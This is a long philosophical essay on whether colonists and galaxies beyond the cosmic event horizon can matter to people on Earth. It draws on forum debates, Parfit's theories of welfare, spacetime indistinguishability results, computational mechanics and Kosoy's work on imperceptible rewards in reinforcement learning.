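The commenter on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* who treated existence as a relation between things offered a more promising argument. Yudkowsky had said that a photon that vanished at the horizon would have to know when to disappear. The commenter replied that the photon leaves what the commenter called the set closed under interaction that includes Yudkowsky, without having to track its distance from him and switch itself off. This set contains everything that interacts with Yudkowsky, everything that interacts with those things, and so on. A complete description of everything in the set would no longer have to include the photon.

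This position avoids Yudkowsky's strongest objection because it needs no extra law to delete the photon. Nothing happens to the photon or the colonists when they stop "existing relative to us", and the colonists go on eating, talking and raising children. Their lives would matter less to us only if nothing can matter to a person unless it exists relative to that person, which is what the sceptic set out to show.

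It is also unclear whether the colony leaves the set. A chain of inhabited galaxies could link Earth to the colony, each close enough to exchange messages with the next. If the set contains lasting things such as galaxies, this chain would put the colony in it. The commenter could instead define the set as containing only events whose effects can still get back to Earth. But this would no longer be interaction in the usual sense, because the senders affect the colonists even though no effect comes back. Anyone who says that the colonists don't exist relative to the senders therefore has to ignore the senders' effect on the colonists, which determines whether they eat.

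Another participant saw no point in the argument, because someone who believes that the universe ends at the limits of his past and future light cones expects exactly the same experiences as Yudkowsky does. But two people who expect the same experiences for the rest of their lives can still disagree about what to do before the launch, such as whether to pack a machine that the colonists will need.

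### The daughter who has left for good

The most heated argument about this view took place in the discussion of *The Fabric of Real Things*. One participant, called the sceptic below, believed in objects he could not currently perceive, but not in objects so far away that he could never interact with them, even indirectly. He wrote that if such objects existed, they did not exist in any meaningful way.

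Somebody asked the sceptic to imagine that his beloved daughter wanted to join a colony beyond his horizon. Surely, the questioner argued, being sad never to see her again but proud that she was following her dream is different from wondering why she wanted to die. The sceptic saw no difference, because he would never be able to tell whether she had died at the horizon, died two days after crossing it, or lived forever. Once she was out of reach, he said, she would be an abstract idea with no predictive power.

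Another participant then offered him a hundred dollars to inject the daughter today with a poison that does nothing for a month and then kills her instantly and painlessly. She leaves tomorrow and crosses the horizon next week. If she were staying at home, he would refuse. If he knew for certain that something else would kill her next week, he might as well accept, because the poison would never affect her. The participant asked which of these two cases her departure resembles.

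The sceptic admitted that his intuitions told him not to poison his daughter, but he called them broken. He thought that he enjoyed the idea of her being alive, and that poisoning her would make this harder to imagine. One participant replied that he preferred the man with the broken intuitions. He added that if starships existed, other people would have to restrain anybody who sincerely believed that travellers vanish, like any other would-be murderer. It also emerged in the discussion that such a person could, by his own belief, destroy any enemy without poison by flying far enough away. The sceptic answered that if your enemies can never reach you again, the war is over, and that wanting them dead is only a desire for vengeance, which he considered another broken intuition.

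He also complained that thought experiments of this kind rely on hidden moral assumptions and prove nothing about what exists. He was right that a father's horror at poisoning his daughter is not good evidence that she will survive the crossing. The participant who preferred his intuitions called such preferences evidence but conceded that it was weak. The offer still shows what the sceptic's position would permit, and that his appeal to prediction doesn't settle the matter. As he says, believing that his daughter still exists will not help him predict anything he observes after she has gone. But he has to decide about the poison while she is in front of him, and he needs to know what it will do to her.

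Another participant asked whether he would pay a dollar to send a rescue team to a torture victim on the other side of the planet, whom he would never meet. He can consistently say yes, since he *could* meet the victim. But if he never does, it is hard to see why the possibility of meeting should make the victim's pain important, or why losing that possibility should make his daughter's death unimportant.

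A more sympathetic participant distinguished two reasons for wanting the daughter to live. A father who only wants her company has already lost it when she leaves, and might accept the hundred dollars. A father who is glad that she is alive would refuse, because she still experiences her own existence. This participant had asked his nine-year-old daughter whether she would mind her friends dying if she lived in a virtual-reality machine where they still seemed real. She said she wouldn't, as long as the machine also erased her memories so that she felt no guilt. Her request to have her memories erased suggests that she cared about more than what she would see.

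### What is good for the person who stays

The claim about value, which philosophers often call the experience requirement, doesn't depend on that dispute. Someone who accepts it can agree that the daughter exists, that she may be happy or miserable, and that statements about her are true or false. They deny only that her fate can be good or bad *for her father* once no news of it can reach him.

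The most influential discussion is *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) that compares theories about what is in a person's interest. One of them, Preference-Hedonism, meets the experience requirement. It counts only features of a person's life that the person can detect by introspection, and it ranks them by the person's own preferences. When Sigmund Freud was dying, he refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, so on this theory thinking in torment was better for him. The theory also implies that a deception you never discover is not bad for you, however much you wanted to avoid it.

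Desire theories drop the requirement that something must affect your experience to benefit you. The simplest, which Parfit calls the Unrestricted Theory, implies that your life goes better whenever any of your desires is fulfilled. Parfit tests it by imagining that you meet a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal and, out of sympathy, strongly want the stranger to recover. You never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without your knowing. The theory implies that this recovery makes your own life go better. Parfit finds that implausible and rejects the theory.

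Philosophers usually call this case the stranger on the train. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, explains why it causes trouble for the theory that welfare consists in fulfilled desires. A desire is fulfilled when the thing desired happens, whether or not anybody feels fulfilled. Since people have desires about things all over the world, the theory makes their welfare depend on events that never affect their lives. Heathwood calls this the problem of remote desires and thinks no solution has won general acceptance. A desire for the happiness of people 12 billion light years away is an extreme example.

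Parfit's remedy is the Success Theory, which counts only desires about your own life, so the stranger's recovery does you no good. He illustrates the theory with an exile who can never learn what happens to his children, which puts him in much the same position as the senders. If an avalanche kills one of the children, this is not bad for the exile, even though he wanted the child to live. But if he tried hard to be a good parent and his children's lives go wrong partly because of his mistakes, he has failed at something central to his own life, and this is bad for him even if he never knows.

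The same distinction applies to a colony. Its destruction by an asteroid is not bad for the people on Earth who wished it well, but if the colonists starve because the senders forgot a machine, the senders' lives have gone worse, provided that founding a thriving colony was one of their main ambitions. A well-wisher could try to get round this restriction by saying that he wants to live the life of someone whose colonists flourish. Parfit would reply that this is not a desire about his own life. Nothing happens to Confucius when you cut your cheek while shaving, even though it becomes true that he lived on a planet where somebody later cut a cheek.

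When a ship arrives to found one of the most distant colonies, its senders will have been dead for billions of years. Parfit thinks that this makes no difference. Death only ensures that they will never know what happens, and if their ignorance was irrelevant while they lived, it is irrelevant afterwards. But Heathwood describes a version of desire theory, by Mark Overvold, that counts only desires for things that cannot be true at a time unless the person exists then. On that version, nothing that happens in a colony founded after the senders' deaths can benefit or harm them.

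The Success Theory may leave out too much. Heathwood points out that many people want their team to win as strongly as they want many things that concern their own lives. A victory seems to be good for them, although the desire is not about their own lives. A civilisation might support its colony in the same way, so the well-wishers may have a stake in the colony after all.

The table applies the three theories to a colony that starves beyond the reply limit, where nobody on Earth will find out.

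| Theory | Bad for a well-wisher who took no part? | Bad for a sender whose mistake caused it? | Bad for the colonists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-Hedonism | No | No | Yes |
| Success Theory | No | Yes, if founding a thriving colony was an ambition of the sender's | Yes |
| Unrestricted Theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The theories disagree about whether the colony's fate is good or bad for people on Earth, but they agree that hunger is bad for the colonists, who feel it and want it to stop. Parfit was likewise asking whether the stranger's recovery is good for *you*. On all of these theories it is good for the stranger, which is what you wanted. The experience requirement therefore does not by itself imply that the colony's fate does not matter. That conclusion needs the further premise that people have reason to care only about what is good for themselves. On that premise, a person has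 no reason to help a stranger in the next street either, except for the pleasure of helping.

A sceptic who wants to include the neighbours but exclude the colonists must instead assume that an experience has value for us only if people here can come to know about it. This assumption restricts whose experiences count and no longer concerns what is good for whom. It also has strange results near the reply limit.

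### Two happy colonies and one greeting

Suppose two equally happy colonies orbit neighbouring stars, and each lasts a billion years. One is a light year inside the reply limit for the ships that founded it, and the other is a light year outside. Space has roughly doubled in size by the time the ships arrive, so the two light years between the stars have grown to about four, which is about the distance from the Sun to its nearest neighbour.

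A greeting from the inner colony can reach Earth only if it is sent within about four years of landing. The colony is one light year inside the limit, so the outward journey and the reply are each one light year shorter than for a colony at the limit, which leaves two light years of comoving distance to spare. Space will have grown to about 2.1 times its present size, so light will take about four years to cover that distance. No message from the outer colony will reach Earth, even one sent on the day the colony lands.

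If something has value for people here only when they can come to know about it, the first four years of the inner colony count and the rest of its billion years do not. A child born there in the fifth year does not count, although one born in the third year does, at least for a while. Nothing that happens in the outer colony counts, even though colonists could travel between the two colonies and would notice no difference.

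Even those four years would be barely observable from home. On Ord's figures for the expansion, a greeting sent on the day of landing would take about 380 billion years to arrive. By then, expansion would have stretched it by a factor of about four billion, so each second of the greeting would take about 130 years to receive. It seems odd that how much the colonists' happiness matters to us should depend on whether anybody at home is still listening.

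The sceptic might say that the greeting itself matters because somebody here experiences it. On that view, if the senders built an automatic beacon that transmitted a cheerful message whether or not the colonists were happy, it would be just as valuable as a thriving colony, as long as nobody at home found out. This is Parfit's undetected deception on a larger scale, and anybody who objects to the substitution cares about something besides the greeting.

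The sceptic can accept all this without contradiction. He would probably say that our discomfort comes from imagining the later colonists, and that imagining them does not make them matter. He can also point out that every boundary looks arbitrary to people who live near it. But most boundaries we tolerate, such as a voting age, stand in for a difference that matters and is hard to measure. It is hard to name any such difference between the two colonies, and the father who accepts the hundred dollars has to rely on the same boundary.

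Another defence is to value the sending and not the outcome. People on Earth can experience the courage of the crew and the generosity of the people who built the ships, and these are the same for both colonies, so the arbitrary boundary disappears. However, generous senders check the seals and pack spare parts because they want the colonists to live. If the outcome has no value, their care is a mistake, and it is puzzling that a mistake should make the sending admirable. The defender could answer that such care is good even when it has no basis, since a generous society is pleasant to live in. But that gives the senders no reason to check the seals when nobody is watching.

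The remaining defence is to count the colonists' own experience, since the experience requirement is only that a person's good must enter that person's experience, not *ours*. Both colonies and the daughter then count in full. The defender can still hold that a galaxy without any minds has no value, and that colonists who never learn they were deceived are no worse off for it.

But this concedes much of what Yudkowsky's side wanted. The senders would be packing the machine for the sake of experiences that the colonists will have every day but that the senders will never confirm by observation.

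## The view that some other observer's predictions are enough

Someone who counts the colonists' own experience can keep a weaker form of the sceptic's demand for observation. On this middle position, a difference matters only if some observer, not necessarily the valuer, could notice it. What happens beyond the horizon doesn't affect anything that people on Earth will observe, but it does affect what the colonists observe. If the senders forget the machine, the colonists will feel the resulting hunger.

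The middle position excludes distinctions that nobody anywhere would notice, but it does not exclude Yudkowsky's undetectable demons, because their victims would notice the torture. Anyone who adopts this position therefore still needs some way to judge which distant observers are real.

The position takes three forms, depending on who the observers must be. They may be people who actually live at the place, a chain of people whose observable regions overlap, or hypothetical people who would see certain things if they were there.

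### People on the spot

Suppose the senders rank outcomes by what the colonists will see and feel. These are observables for the colonists, but the senders have to derive them from their world model, where they are latent variables, as is the colonists' existence. The senders now care about a different part of the model, but they cannot check that part any better than before.

A defender can answer that this confuses how the senders learn about the value with what the value consists in. A patient's pain is bad because the patient feels it, even though the doctor only infers it. This is a good answer, but it makes the value depend on who exists and what they experience, not just on what anyone predicts.

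Suppose a fault in the colony's reactor will kill everybody in their sleep one night in the tenth year. Until that night, the colonists observe the same things as they would with a sound reactor, and afterwards nobody is left to observe anything. A colonist who predicted that she would wake up was wrong, but she never finds out. To count the deaths as a loss, the senders have to compare the lives that exist with and without the fault, and they can work out which lives those are only from their world model.

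Norton (2009), in *The Inductive Significance of Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, describes a whole universe with this feature. It stops at a certain moment, and observers who reach that moment cease to exist, so nobody records that time has ended. Anyone living just before the end has the same evidence as someone in a universe that goes on.

### A chain of overlapping views

Our descendants could together see more places than any single observer ever could. They could travel to any place in the affectable universe and wait there for light to arrive, so everything they could see lies within 16.5 + 62.9 = 79.4 billion light years of Earth. Ord calls this region the ultimately observable universe. It has about twice the volume of the region that will ever be visible from Earth. Even moving to the relatively nearby Virgo cluster would eventually bring into view some 2.5 billion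 galaxies that people on Earth will never see.

A valuer could therefore say that a distant place matters if it belongs to a chain of this kind, in which neighbouring observers can see some of the same things. But observers in the chain cannot always relay news to Earth. Suppose ships travelling at almost the speed of light settle one galaxy 8 billion light years away and another 12 billion light years away in the same direction. A ship travels 12 billion light years to the farther colony, and its greeting travels 4 billion back to the nearer one. Together they use up 16 of the 16.5 billion light years that light can still cover. Only half a billion remain, and Earth is 8 billion away, so the nearer colony cannot pass the greeting on to Earth. On Ord's figures, the nearer colony can follow roughly the first two billion years of the farther colony's history. People on Earth can receive about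 a billion years of news from the nearer colony, but all of it is sent before the greeting arrives there.

Longer chains are even harder to survey. Ord points out that the two ends may share neither a past nor a future, so no event has ever affected both and reports from both can never reach the same place. For places more than about 126 billion light years apart, this is true of everything that ever happens at either place. Each observer in the chain may know something about their neighbours, but can represent the whole chain only in a world model.

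The boundary of the ultimately observable universe also moves. As the affectable universe shrinks, our descendants can reach fewer places to observe from, so the limit, now 79.4 billion light years, is falling by about one light year per year. If a galaxy had value because our descendants could observe it, a galaxy just inside the limit would lose its value next year without itself changing. A defender of the view can avoid this by counting the inhabitants of distant galaxies as links in the chain of observers. The chain might then continue without limit, but whether those galaxies have inhabitants is another latent variable.

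### Observers who might have been there

The view covers more cases if the observers need not exist. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill described matter as a permanent possibility of sensation. On his account, saying that there is a table in an empty room means only that anyone who went in would see and feel it. Likewise, saying that there is a colony beyond the horizon would mean only that a visitor would find it there. This version can also give value to a beautiful, uninhabited galaxy, since a visitor would enjoy looking at it.

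It is hard to say what makes it true that a visitor would find one thing rather than another. The senders can work out that a visitor would find healthy colonists only by reasoning from the ship's design, its cargo and the laws that govern engines and crops, which are the facts the visitor's experiences were supposed to replace. Mill could reply that the laws are only regular patterns among possible sensations. But the senders would then have to extend those patterns from sensations people have had to sensations nobody will ever have. Yudkowsky extends tested laws to the colony in the same way, so appealing to imaginary visitors removes none of his assumptions.

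Which visitor we imagine also matters. A visitor looking through a window would see the same smiling faces if machines had replaced the colonists. A visitor with better instruments might detect the replacement but would still have to infer happiness from the readings. Only the colonists could observe their own happiness directly, and if the colony exists, they are actual observers rather than merely possible ones.

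### Universes that no observer can tell apart

All the observations anyone could make, at every place and time, might still not settle everything that could matter. A theorem about general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, shows that they would not settle the overall shape of the universe. Norton illustrates this with an ant on an endless flat sheet of paper. If the ant can survey only the nearest 10,000 square feet, it cannot tell the sheet from one rolled into a cylinder a mile around.

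General relativity describes a possible universe as a spacetime, made up of all events and the geometrical relations between them. An observer at an event can have evidence only about that event's past light cone. In *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-Times* (1977), Malament therefore defined one spacetime as weakly indistinguishable from a second if, for every event in the first, some event in the second has a past light cone with the same structure. The second spacetime may contain things that nobody in the first ever sees, so the relation can hold in one direction only. An odd consequence for time travel is that nobody can ever be certain that their spacetime contains no path leading back into its own past, although somebody could find out if it did contain one.

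Malament conjectured that almost every spacetime has such a counterpart, and Manchak (2008), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime*, proved it. The only exceptions are spacetimes in which a single event has the whole of spacetime in its past, and these necessarily allow time travel. The proof builds the second universe out of copies of the first:

1. Choose an endless list of events whose past light cones together cover the original universe.
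2. Make a copy of the universe for each event on the list, and cut a slit in each copy somewhere outside that event's past light cone.
3. Place a further copy, with slits of its own, between each copy and the next, and join the edges of the slits so that whatever enters a slit comes out in a neighbouring copy.

The result is an endless chain of universes connected by wormholes. Every past light cone in the original universe appears intact somewhere in the chain, because the slits avoid it. The chain also satisfies the same local conditions as the original, meaning conditions such as Einstein's equation that depend only on what spacetime is like in arbitrarily small regions. Malament had argued that the method copies matter along with geometry, so looking at stars would not help an observer tell the two apart. Linford (2026), in *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the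 Universe*, extends the theorem to argue that observers cannot infer whether physical reality as a whole had a beginning.

The construction can affect the colony too. In one of the copies, a slit could lie across the ship's route, beyond the last point from which news could reach Earth. The senders in that copy would have the same evidence as senders whose ship arrives safely.

Manchak (2025) claims in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It* that even the collective data of all possible observers cannot distinguish the two universes. This is correct if the data are a collection of separate reports, since the definition matches events one at a time and the proof puts the light cones in separate copies. In the original universe, however, many of those light cones overlap. Someone who knew exactly which events in one report were the same as which events in another could fit the reports together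 and recover the whole universe. But no observer can collect all of that information, because any reports that reach one place lie in that place's past light cone, and the theorem applies to that light cone as well.

This is a problem for the middle position, because the number of people can depend on how the reports fit together. Norton discusses a simplified de Sitter spacetime, which expands exponentially, as ours eventually will, but whose space is a one-dimensional circle. The expansion keeps every observer from seeing far enough to measure the circle. A universe with a circle three times as long, containing three copies of everything, therefore looks the same to all its inhabitants. If the original contains one happy colony, the longer version contains three. Someone who thinks that more happy people make a better world will prefer the longer version, and someone who thinks that exact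 duplicates add nothing will rank the two equally, but no observation supports either judgement. Norton notes that such duplication is harder to arrange in three dimensions.

A natural response is that nobody should take a chain of wormholes seriously. In a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2025), one commenter objected that the theorem sets an absurdly high standard for knowledge. By that standard, you do not know that you were ever born, since the universe might have come into existence three seconds ago, complete with your memories. The reply was that the theorem shows more than logical possibility, because our evidence fits both universes equally well even if we assume that the laws we find nearby hold everywhere. Insofar as Yudkowsky's tested laws are local, they cannot settle which universe we are in either, because they hold in both.

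Other kinds of inductive reasoning can favour one universe. Norton argues that, since nobody has ever seen a wormhole, we should expect not to meet one, and that Occam's razor counts against invisible duplicates. But he finds it hard to say what justifies these inferences. When we predict that a radioactive atom will decay within ten half-lives, quantum theory gives the probability as 99.9 per cent. General relativity gives no probabilities for the different ways an observed region might continue. Physicists often rule out a universe that stops for no reason by assuming that nature creates as much as it can, but the same assumption would favour the universe with more duplicates. Norton calls such inferences "opaque", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to give them up.

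Solomonoff's weighting offers a possible justification, since it favors shorter programs, and a program that cuts and joins copies of a universe needs more instructions than one that does not. But the weighting is a rule for choosing between world models, and nobody's observations can confirm that the chosen model is right.

Some assumptions about the universe as a whole can also help, but not all do. According to a reply on Leiter Reports, the shorter and longer de Sitter universes remain indistinguishable even if we assume that space looks the same in every direction and that the full state of the universe at one time fixes everything else. *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* (2021) identifies other properties that allow past light cones to determine all or much of a spacetime. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) adds that we can reject some alternatives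 as unphysical and that working cosmologists worry about other questions. The senders have little reason to fear that a wormhole will swallow their ship, but dismissing that possibility requires a judgement about the structure of the universe that no observer's data can settle.

### One galaxy in an empty sky

The theorem's wormholes are far-fetched, but ordinary physics will produce a similar situation. Krauss and Scherrer (2007), in *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology*, asked what astronomers born after the other galaxies have disappeared from view would conclude about the universe. These astronomers would see one large galaxy, formed from the Milky Way, Andromeda and their companions, in an otherwise empty sky.

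Our other evidence for the Big Bang will also fade. By a cosmic age of 100 billion years, the expansion will have weakened the microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe, by a factor of about a trillion. When the universe is about 25 times its present age, the thin gas between the stars will keep this radiation out of the galaxy. Helium from the Big Bang makes up about a quarter of ordinary matter today, but helium made in stars could eventually raise the total to 60 per cent, which would hide the original share.

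These astronomers could not use Einstein's theory to correct their mistake. The theory requires a universe to expand or contract only if matter fills it evenly, and they would seem to live in a galaxy surrounded by empty space. They could work out from the ages of its stars that the galaxy had existed for a limited time, but Krauss and Scherrer argue that they would still believe in a single galaxy in a static universe, much as astronomers did around 1900. That model would predict everything they could observe from their galaxy as accurately as the true one. Anyone who penalises long computations, as Schmidhuber does, would have a reason to prefer it.

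Suppose these astronomers also hold the middle position. They would give full weight to what people in other galaxies observe, but their model contains no other galaxies, so they count nobody outside their own. Astronomers in another isolated group may reach the same conclusion about us. The inhabitants of each group can observe themselves, but nobody in either group can observe that both are inhabited. We count both groups only because we live early enough for our world model to contain them.

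Bamonti (2024), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, considers what would happen to science in such a "barren" universe. The philosopher Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by gaining knowledge, which requires new evidence. Finnur Dellsén holds that it progresses by gaining understanding, which requires correct explanations or predictions of real phenomena. Bamonti argues that neither account would apply to cosmology once observations of other galaxies had stopped. Laboratory models of distant phenomena would not replace those observations, since they cannot show that the phenomena actually occur. He dates the change to about 61.6 billion years from now, whereas Krauss and Scherrer expect the other galaxies to take roughly 100 billion years to pass beyond the horizon.

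Bamonti sketches one way progress could continue after that, if we wanted a concept of progress that survived the loss of data, though he does not claim that it must continue. Scientists could keep making their theories more connected and coherent, for instance by combining the theory of dark energy with the theory of rapid expansion in the very early universe. He calls the result structural understanding and says that it need not be true, so a valuer could not use it to find out whether the colonists exist. Two equally coherent theories might have different implications about whether other galaxies have inhabitants, and someone deciding whom to care about would need to know which theory was right.

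The astronomers might do better by consulting ancient archives, if any survive. *The End of Cosmology*, a later article by Krauss and Scherrer for general readers, questions whether anyone would believe them. The astronomers could also send a probe to test for expansion, but it would travel for billions of years and need about as much power as a star to report back. Suppose an archive contains the launch records of our colony ship. The records would not help anyone predict the sky, so an astronomer who kept only what improved those predictions would throw them away. A colleague who trusted the records would make the same forecasts, but would also believe that the colony had been founded and that its people might still be alive.

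## What one observer's predictions leave undecided: a worked example

The astronomer who discards the launch records keeps only the information that improves forecasts of the sky. Mathematicians can specify exactly how little information that is, so we can calculate what a valuer loses by keeping nothing else.

### The least a forecaster has to remember

The definition comes from computational mechanics, a branch of the theory of random processes. A history here means the complete record of an observer's past observations. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, count two histories h and h′ as equivalent when

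P(future observations | h) = P(future observations | h′)

for every possible future, however long. They call each group of equivalent histories a causal state. This is the minimal predictive state. Somebody who knows which group the actual history belongs to, and has forgotten everything else, can forecast as well as somebody who remembers it all.

If the observations are tosses of a fair coin, every history leads to the same forecast, so there is only one group and nothing to remember. If they come from a lamp that alternates between red and green, the forecaster has to remember the last colour, which takes one bit.

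Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no grouping of histories gives better forecasts than the causal states, and that any grouping that forecasts equally well takes at least as much memory. A group that mixed histories from two causal states would leave the forecaster unsure which of two forecasts applied, so an equally good grouping can only split the causal states. Splitting them means remembering past details that make no difference to future observations, which eventually include whether a colony ship was launched.

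Their proofs assume that the forecaster knows the exact probabilities, uses no outside information and watches a process whose statistics never change. A single launch violates the last assumption, but the definition and the argument about mixed groups still apply at any one date. People also choose whether to launch. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends the theory to processes that respond to inputs. In this version, histories are equivalent only if they lead to the same forecasts whatever the observer does next.

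### Three models of one dark sky

Suppose people on Earth can either launch a colony ship or do nothing. The launch itself reduces value by 10 units, and doing nothing is worth 0. Earth receives regular pulses from the ship until it crosses the event horizon, and nothing after that. Real pulses would fade gradually, but the example treats them as stopping at the crossing. Three world models describe the same events up to the crossing but different events after it.

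| Model | After the crossing | Expected value of the outcome | Net value of launching | Earth's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The colony lives on, with a 0.9 chance of flourishing (+100) and a 0.1 chance of misery (−50) | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−50) = 85 | +75 | Pulses, then darkness |
| B | All matter vanishes as it crosses | 0 | −10 | Pulses, then darkness |
| C | Every colony ends in misery (−50) | −50 | −60 | Pulses, then darkness |

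For each choice a (launching or staying) and each possible record o, the three models give the same probability:

P_A(o | a) = P_B(o | a) = P_C(o | a).

The models agree about the ship's engines and transmitter, which the pulses sent before the crossing depend on, and nothing sent after the crossing arrives. People who relied on different models would therefore always make the same forecasts, but they would disagree by up to 135 units about the value of launching.

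While the pulses are still arriving, a forecaster has to remember whether there was a launch, because only a launch leads to more pulses. After the last pulse, the sky will stay dark whether or not a ship ever left, so the histories "launched" and "never launched" fall into the same causal state. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes the memory in causal states as the minimum needed to reproduce a process, and reproducing a permanently dark sky takes no memory.

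If people can still look up the launch in an archive on Earth, remembering it helps them predict what they will read, so the two histories stay separate. But nothing that happened to the colonists after the crossing can enter the archive or any other part of Earth's history, so no grouping of histories can separate the outcomes in which they flourished, suffered or vanished.

Consider a valuer without an archive whose utility depends only on the minimal predictive state after the crossing. There is only one such state, so the outcome has the same value whether or not the ship left. Launching subtracts 10 and adds nothing, so its net value is −10 whichever model is true. That is the right answer in model B and the wrong one in the other two. This valuer acts as if the colonists vanish, so caring only about what helps prediction is not neutral between the models.

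Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems don't imply that we should do this. They point out that Occam's razor applies only after someone has chosen a task, and the task they choose is prediction. A state that is sufficient for prediction may not be sufficient for choosing well. In control theory, *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) requires a sufficient state to determine both how the state will change and the costs the agent will incur. A problem with hidden variables reduces to one without them only if the state determines both. The standard choice, according to *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), is a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible condition of the world. In model A, the belief state is "0.9 flourishing, 0.1 misery" after a launch and "no colony" without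 one, even though the sky looks the same in both cases.

### Putting an average in place of the colonists

Defenders of prediction-based value can accept that the minimal predictive state is too small and let value depend on the whole history of observations and choices. This gives them a strong argument, because as long as the world model stays fixed, any utility function over latent variables can be replaced by one that depends only on the history and leads to the same choices.

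The proof is short. Let z stand for everything latent, such as how the colonists fare. Let h be the full history, including the senders' own actions, and let U(z, h) be their utility. The substitute is the average utility given the history:

V(h) = Σ_z P(z | h) · U(z, h).

A policy π is a rule that chooses each action on the basis of the history so far. The expected utility of following π is

Σ_h P_π(h) · Σ_z P(z | h) · U(z, h) = Σ_h P_π(h) · V(h),

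and the right-hand side is the expected value of V under the same policy. Every policy therefore scores the same on V as on U, and whichever policy is best for one is best for the other. The proof depends on P(z | h) being the same for every policy. It is, because a policy chooses actions from h alone, so anyone who already knows h learns nothing more about z by also learning the policy.

In model A, V is 75 for the history "launch, pulses, darkness" and 0 for "no launch, darkness". A sender who consulted only this table would launch, as would one who cared about the colonists. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) derives the same equality for rewards that accumulate over time and calls the substitute the "perceived effective reward".

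The result is correct, but the numbers in the table depend on the world model. The entry for launching is −10 under model B and −60 under model C. No observation on Earth can show that the 75 should have been −60, because the models behind these two values predict the same darkness.

The table is also hard to extend without thinking about the colonists. Suppose an engineer invents a better seal that raises the chance of flourishing from 0.9 to 0.99. The entry for launching with this seal should be 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−50) − 10 = 88.5, so the senders should give up as much as 13.5 units for it. They can work this out only by considering how the seal affects the colonists. A table that listed 75 for launching and 0 for staying could belong to somebody who simply likes launches and would give up nothing for the seal.

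Another difference appears if the senders can change their own beliefs. Suppose a drug would make them certain that the colony will flourish, which would raise the entry for launching from 75 to 90. Senders whose goal is a high entry in the table have a reason to take the drug, but senders who care about the colonists would judge it by their own current beliefs and see that it helps nobody. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay about what human values refer to, makes the same distinction. An agent's choices depend only on its estimates, but people want others to be happy, which is different from wanting a high estimate of their happiness. The proof does not cover this case because the drug changes the model that the proof holds fixed.

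### A prior that later observations cannot change

If the observations don't favour any of the models, the probabilities that the senders gave them before launch have to do all the work. By Bayes' rule, the odds of B against A after any data are

(odds before the data) × P(data | B) / P(data | A).

The last fraction is always 1, because both models assign the same probability to any given data. Suppose model B needs 20 extra bits to state the law that makes matter vanish. By Solomonoff's weighting, the odds of B against A are then about one to a million before launch, when the last pulse arrives, and a trillion years later.

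The decision to launch depends surprisingly little on those 20 bits. Let p_A, p_B and p_C be the probabilities of the models. Launching is worthwhile when

75·p_A − 10·p_B − 60·p_C > 0.

If A and B are the only candidates, the senders should launch unless B is at least 7.5 times as probable as A.

Model C is a more serious rival. If A and C are the only candidates, launching stops being worthwhile once C is 1.25 times as probable as A. Counting bits does little to lower C's probability either, because C needs no strange law of physics, only a gloomy generalisation about human societies. "Every colony ends in misery" may even be shorter to state than a model that has to specify a chance of 0.9.

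However, evidence about other colonies can test model C's gloomy generalisation. If the senders first set up colonies close enough to report back, one flourishing colony would refute C as stated. One miserable colony would multiply the odds of C against A by ten, since A gave that result a probability of only 0.1. The three models are equivalent only for the single ship in the example. A model in which nearby colonies fare as in A and misery begins at Earth's horizon would avoid every such test, but it would need an extra clause about the horizon, as B does, which adds bits to its description.

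The senders can therefore correct part of their table by observation, because news from near colonies changes the entries for distant ones to the extent that the senders expect both to obey the same generalisations. Only a prior can count against models that make an exception for places out of sight. This is again Yudkowsky's distinction between implied and additional invisibles, and someone who rejects his way of counting bits could set the odds differently without making any of their predictions worse.

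### Rewards that an agent cannot perceive

Kosoy's essay is about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience how to obtain more reward. The usual theory assumes that the agent perceives its reward. Kosoy drops this assumption, because people often work for things they do not perceive. Her example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a charity that prevents malaria in Africa, usually without seeing the result.

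She shows that agents cannot learn about some imperceptible rewards. In her simplest case, an agent has two actions and always sees the same thing. One action leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with a reward of 0. The agent knows each state's reward, but not which action leads to which state. It can switch between the states at any time, so no early mistake is permanent. It still never learns which action to take, because it sees the same thing either way.

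This failure does not show up in the substitute V, which in this case is one half whatever the agent does, so the agent appears to be doing as well as possible. Kosoy measures how much the agent is missing with Bayesian regret. This is the difference between what the agent can expect and what it could expect if it knew the true environment from the start. If each round counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, the uninformed agent expects a total of 50, while an agent that knew which action was which would obtain 99.5.

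The colony ship gives a similar result. Suppose the senders think that A, B and C are equally likely. Launching then has an expected value of (75 − 10 − 60)/3, or about 1.7. Senders who knew the true model would launch only in A, so their expected value would be (75 + 0 + 0)/3 = 25. The regret is therefore about 23.3. But if the table of averages replaces the latent values, launching is worth 1.7 in every model. Knowing which model produces Earth's observations, which are the same in all three, then adds nothing, and the regret falls to 0. The senders still launch, but after the substitution launching can no longer be a mistake in any of the models.

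Kosoy's remedy is to restrict what an agent can value. She requires two states of the world to have the same reward if the agent would make the same observations in both, whatever policy it followed. She also requires the reward of a random mixture of states to be the average of their rewards, and small changes in observable behaviour to make only small changes in reward. She proves that a reward function meets these conditions exactly when the agent could run an experiment that is certain to end and whose average result equals the reward of the state in which it began.

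The agent does not have to perform the experiment often. Kosoy describes an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by working levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look, but doing so ruins the paperclips. So it never sees most of the paperclips it values, though it could have checked how many there were.

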